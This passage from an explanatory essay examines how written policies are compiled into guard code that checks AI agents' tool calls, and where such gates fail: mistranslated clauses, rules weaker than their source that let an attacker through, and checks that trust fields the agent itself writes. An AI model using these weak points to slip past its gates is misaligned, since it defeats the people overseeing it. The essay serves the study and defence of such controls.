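A car with h at or above zero can therefore always stop in time. The filter lets the driver do anything while h is positive and brakes when h reaches zero. In general, the engineer must show that every state with h ≥ 0 is acceptable, and that wherever h = 0, some available action keeps h from falling. Together, these checks on individual states cover every future path. A payment agent could need to look ahead in the same way, since a payment that leaves money in the account today may leave too little for tomorrow's bill.

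The method needs a model of how the system moves. According to Wang and colleagues, classical methods work well when there are few variables and the engineer can write down the equations. With many variables, engineers usually train a neural network to represent h. They must then verify the network, but unlike someone with a learned fraud gate, they can check it against equations of motion and a written definition of the unsafe states.

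The computation this check requires grows quickly with the number of variables. If it needs a grid with 100 points along each variable, a system with five variables has 10 billion points to check. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the system will visit only a tiny fraction of them. While the system runs, their monitor calculates a region that must contain every state the system could reach in the near future, and verifies the learned function only there. If the check fails, the monitor raises an alarm early enough for a backup controller to take over.

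Such a guarantee lasts only as long as the lookahead, and the monitor has to finish each check before the next observation arrives. The monitor also needs a reliable prediction of the states the system could reach and a safe fallback. Both exist for some vehicles and spacecraft. For an agent that browses websites and writes code, the states it could reach in the next minute may include almost anything, and stopping halfway may cause harm, for example if the agent has cancelled a booking but not yet made its replacement.

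Baheri and Wei's bound, described earlier, is one attempt to do this for tool-using agents. Because it holds for any model behind their filter, it covers whatever the agent does after a refusal. But the bound relies on a short list of yes-or-no facts. If that list omits a relevant fact, such as whether a record is out of date, the proof covers a simpler system than the one in use.

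## Whether the written rule is the intended rule

Baheri and Wei's bound depends on which facts someone thought to list, and a written policy likewise depends on what someone thought to write. Suppose the compliance team wanted a sanctions limit of 0.52 and a developer typed 0.58. CAGE-Exact would still prove that every record in a neighbourhood satisfies the written rule, but it would approve payments that the team wanted to forbid.

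This is the main objection to the written-rule view. Running the policy as code closes the gap between the gate and the rule, but leaves a gap between the rule and what its authors meant. The premise missing from a learned gate's certificate is missing here too, in a new form:

*For every record z, if the written rule allows the action, its authors would allow it too.*

No one can prove that the written rule is the intended rule, because the intended policy exists only in documents and people's heads. The usual reply is that people can at least read a written rule, test it and correct it clause by clause. Labelled cases sometimes capture an intention better than a rule does, since a reviewer may refuse a payment under an exception that no one thought to write down. But a developer can run the written rule on the same cases and see which clause gives the wrong answer.

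This reply is most convincing when the rule is short. Company policies can run to many pages, and developers now use language models to translate them into code. The value of a proof about that code then depends on whether anyone has checked the translation, and against what.

### From a policy document to guard code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compiles a policy document into guards, short programs that run just before a tool does. In its airline example, customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers may cancel only if they bought insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation.

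A language model finds the passages that apply to each tool and writes examples of requests that comply with or break them. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes the guard and revises it until the guard passes every test or the model runs out of attempts.

These tests compare the code with the model's own reading of the policy. If the model overlooks the insurance condition, the tests will probably omit it too, and a guard that ignores insurance will pass. The researchers therefore also matched policy passages to the airline's 14 tools by hand, as a reference. GPT-4o, the best model overall, found 77 per cent of those passages. It did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document.

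The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand. Guards based on the human matching passed 82 per cent of these on average, and guards based on the model's matching passed 75 per cent. Guards failed more often on compliant requests, which the researchers attribute to coding errors that stopped guards from finishing.

These imperfect guards still raised the agent's success rate from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent on 22 benchmark tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The number of tasks the agent completed in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. But a guard that fails a quarter of the hand-written tests does not faithfully implement the policy, even though it is deterministic and anyone can read it.

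### A proof that two translations agree

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python from a request in plain language. A model also writes the conditions that the function must satisfy, based on the same request. A verifier then tries to prove that if the stated preconditions hold when the function starts, the stated postconditions hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

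Such a proof can catch a mistake in one of the two translations, but not a misreading they share. Suppose the model writes both the function and the postcondition as if a daily limit per recipient were a limit on each payment. The verifier proves that the two agree, but the agent can exceed the daily limit by making several smaller payments.

To reduce this risk, the system asks the user about ambiguities. Here, it might ask whether the limit applies per payment or per day. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is sound only if the user has checked that the conditions match the intended policy.

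A language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's text, and the proof doesn't cover this step either. In an example from the system's prompt, the text includes one recipient's email address but only the name of another, "Dona Jhonson". The extraction tool returns an address for her that appears nowhere in the text. If that address is wrong, the verified function will check the wrong recipient.

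No attack in a benchmark of attacks on agents succeeded with any of the four language models tested. The system made every decision correctly on a benchmark of access rules for hospital databases, and was right 95 to 97 per cent of the time on a benchmark of rules for web agents. These results are better evidence of fidelity than the proof is, because the tests compare the system's behaviour with the benchmarks' answers.

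The proof's contribution is less clear. Asking a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, although the agent then usually completed fewer tasks. When the researchers added the system's stages one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification.

### Rules that block everything or mean the opposite

In *NOMOS*, a preprint about their own system, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) counted how often translation goes wrong. A language model turns each policy clause into a rule with a fixed form, and a program checks the rule against the list of available tools and their arguments. For an airline policy, 29 of 79 candidate rules (37 per cent) had defects that would have stopped them from working properly. For a retail policy, 7 of 53 did (13 per cent).

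One clause required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two that perform it. The program could detect this defect without interpreting the policy, because the rule made its own condition impossible to meet.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, yet it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

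Replay exposed the mistake because the gate was refusing too much. A rule that allows too much is more dangerous, and replay would miss it because it would cause no unusual refusals. In one of the researchers' security tests, an attacker changed a calendar because a compiled condition was weaker than the clause it came from.

In the airline tasks, the compiled gate still cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 per cent (234 of 353) to 2.6 per cent (3 of 116). The researchers judged violations against a separate encoding of the policy's clauses, which is also a translation and could contain errors.

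*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates instructions into Cedar, also checks logic and meaning separately. Deterministic tools check the logic of the generated policy, and a language model judges whether the policy matches the original text.

### Choosing a rule that is strict enough

A translated rule, like a gate, can be stricter than the intended policy and still be safe. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls such a rule sufficient and proposes a way to find one.

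Their example is the requirement that all requests to a payment service be authenticated. A language model proposes several readings. The loosest accepts any valid credentials, such as an API key. A stricter one requires mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides present certificates. The strictest readings require mutual TLS and either a signed token or an approved network address.

A solver arranges the readings by strictness. The method starts with a strict reading that satisfies the requirement and considers progressively looser ones. At each step, it asks a language model only whether the extra cases allowed by the looser reading also satisfy the requirement. If the model's answer is yes, the method accepts the looser reading. Otherwise it keeps the stricter one.

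If the model wrongly refuses to loosen the rule, the gate is only less useful. The gate becomes unsafe only if the model wrongly accepts a looser reading, and the researchers' safety proof assumes that it never does.

Experts judged the method's choices for 20 AWS security properties and found all 20 safe, though by the Wilson formula this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16 per cent. A majority vote among the translations was unsafe in 25 per cent of cases. The same language model made unsafe choices in 25 per cent of cases when asked about whole readings instead of the differences between them, and it rejected every reading in another 30 per cent. On 152 further properties, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that a language model flagged.

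The method can also describe exactly which cases the readings leave unsettled. The developer can then ask the policy's author a specific question, such as whether an API key alone counts as authentication. The answer can depend on context. For example, a service that handles card payments must follow an industry standard that requires proof of authorization specifically for payments.

### What Amazon's 99 per cent measures

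Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates a policy document into logical rules and tests a chatbot's answers against them. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), the 99 per cent figure in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) is the service's accuracy at detecting correct responses from language models. It is not the accuracy of the translation, though readers could take it that way.

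Checking the translation requires a different measurement, because the service judges responses against the translated policy. If the translation has the wrong income limit for a mortgage, the service could reject a chatbot's correct answer and accept a wrong one. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. AWS does not appear to have published how often translated rules match their source documents.

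The service does make it easier to correct a policy clause by clause. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from the generated rules to the original text. Users can also generate scenarios from the rules and mark each as possible or impossible. For the payment policy, a scenario might be an approved payment with a sanctions score of 0.55. A compliance officer who intended a limit of 0.52 would mark it impossible and find the mistake without reading any logic.

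This kind of review is worse at finding omissions. If the translation drops a clause, reviewers have no rule to check and may have no scenario that reveals the loss. Someone has to search the original document for passages that have no corresponding rule. This is probably worth the effort, since Zwerdling and colleagues' best model missed nearly a quarter of the relevant passages.

### Which rules can become code?

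Some clauses can't be translated faithfully into code. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, and using a language model for that would only waste money. But deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If a developer uses code to decide this anyway, the gate might accept every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the error might go unnoticed.

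Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell which conditions a program can check. Four models classified 832 conditions. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with κ between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable by a program, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

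Trusting the more cautious model may not be a reliable approach. On 73 conditions from a working credit agent's rules, GPT-4o was the least cautious of the four models and wrongly classified 71 per cent of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable. Rhodes suggests that agents' rules look mechanical because they mention named data fields.

The reference labels for the regulations came from another language model. On 53 FINRA rules that a person had labelled, all the models tended to be cautious, so the pattern of errors depends on the material. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models may do better. A small reasoning model that Rhodes tested later called conditions checkable even more readily.

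Rhodes first tried to solve the problem with an agreement test. A model wrote a check for each condition, and the system accepted the check if it agreed with a reference language-model judge on cases not used to write the check. The test turned out to measure how well the check copied the judge. If the judge treats every conflict described as "significant" as material, a check that searches for that word will agree with it, even though deciding materiality still requires judgement.

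In five groups of conditions, ordered from lowest to highest agreement with the judge, the share that a program really could check was 56, 75, 63, 62 and 79 per cent. Rhodes describes this as no movement, which is a little too strong. But the 79 per cent figure includes conditions on which the judge always gave the same answer. Among the other accepted conditions, 67 per cent were truly checkable, barely more than the base rate of 62 per cent.

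The replacement is an interventional test, which alters the data to see how the check's result changes. The check must use only fields that the agent cannot write. Its result must change when those fields change, and stay the same when someone rewords the record without changing the facts. For example, a check that reads a field called "customer consent logged" to find out whether the customer consented would fail, because the agent fills in that field and the check would only confirm the agent's own account.

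Rhodes concludes that "intervention cannot certify faithfulness". The interventional test accepted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, and 3 of those 20 were wrong. Accepting only the conditions on which all four models agreed gave 41, of which 7 were wrong. The error rates of 15 and 17 per cent are too close to show a real improvement, and Rhodes reports that the test missed its target. A check can also pass while covering only part of its rule. One check covered only one of its rule's three requirements.

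An appendix describes a preliminary run on synthetic data that used the abandoned agreement test. The run automated about 33 per cent of the checks but lost about 5 points of fidelity compared with sending everything to a judge, more than the target maximum of 2 points. All of the loss came from flagging too much. Rhodes keeps the run as a record but no longer bases any claim on it.

### Proof that a program ran

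Even when a rule can be written as code, outsiders may want evidence that the gate ran it. *ERC-8354*, a proposed Ethereum standard, is designed to prove that a particular program evaluated and allowed a particular action. The public discussion of the proposal calls this guarantee action-level integrity and distinguishes it from interpreter-level fidelity, which means that the program implements the policy its owners intended. The proof does not establish fidelity.

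A program with a sanctions limit of 0.58 would produce a valid proof for every payment it approved, including those the compliance team wanted to forbid. One participant writes that "a deviant interpreter is faithful to itself", and no one could tell such an interpreter from a correct one by the proofs alone.

The proof can still expose an operator who skips the gate, runs a different program or reuses an old approval. To address fidelity, the draft recommends a permanent public record of where the program came from, which specification it follows and how it was reviewed. The record could contain false claims, but readers would know who made them.

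### An email rule in two halves

Many policies, like Ray's rule about emailing personal data, combine a condition that a program can check with one that needs judgement. Ray's rule allows an email exactly when

*every recipient is on the approved list, or the email contains no personal data.*

A developer could try to write the second half as code too, perhaps as a search for words like "passport". That rule would be exact and easy to certify, but it would let through a passport number that appears without any of those words. *PolicyGuard* (2026) calls the keyword lists in a published airline policy "brittle to paraphrase" for this reason. A learned judge, calibrated on labelled violations, would probably be closer to the intended rule.

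The gate can immediately allow any email whose recipients are all approved and consult the judge only about the rest. Suppose the judge misses 5 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of harmless emails. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 emails, the average results would be as follows.

| Recipients | Emails | Violations | Violations allowed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
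| All approved | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one not approved | 100 | 20 | 1 | 8 |

The 900 approvals in the first row are policy-certified for the emails as observed, because the policy allows those emails whatever they contain. A bad judge can't affect these approvals. The proof assumes that the list is current and that each email goes only to the addresses the gate checked. The second assumption would fail if, for example, an approved address belonged to a mailing list with outside members.

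The other 100 decisions depend on the judge, so they have at most the statistical guarantee from calibration. In every 1,000 emails, the gate allows about one that is forbidden, but it still misses 5 per cent of violations because they are all among the emails the judge decides. The exact half decides 90 per cent of the emails but does not make it any harder to leak data to an outsider.

The gate as a whole is therefore not policy-certified. A developer who needs a proof for every approval could remove the judge and block all emails to unapproved recipients. This stricter rule is sufficient in Acar and Goldweber's sense, because the policy permits every email the rule allows. It would block all 20 violations, but also 80 legitimate emails instead of 8. The developer could let some of those through by adding another exact rule, such as one allowing fixed messages that a person has already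 checked for personal data.

Even the exact part of the policy may not match what its writers intended. For example, a company may have approved its payroll provider to receive salary details but not medical records. A single list of approved recipients can't express this difference, so a gate that correctly enforces the list would also let medical records through to the provider.
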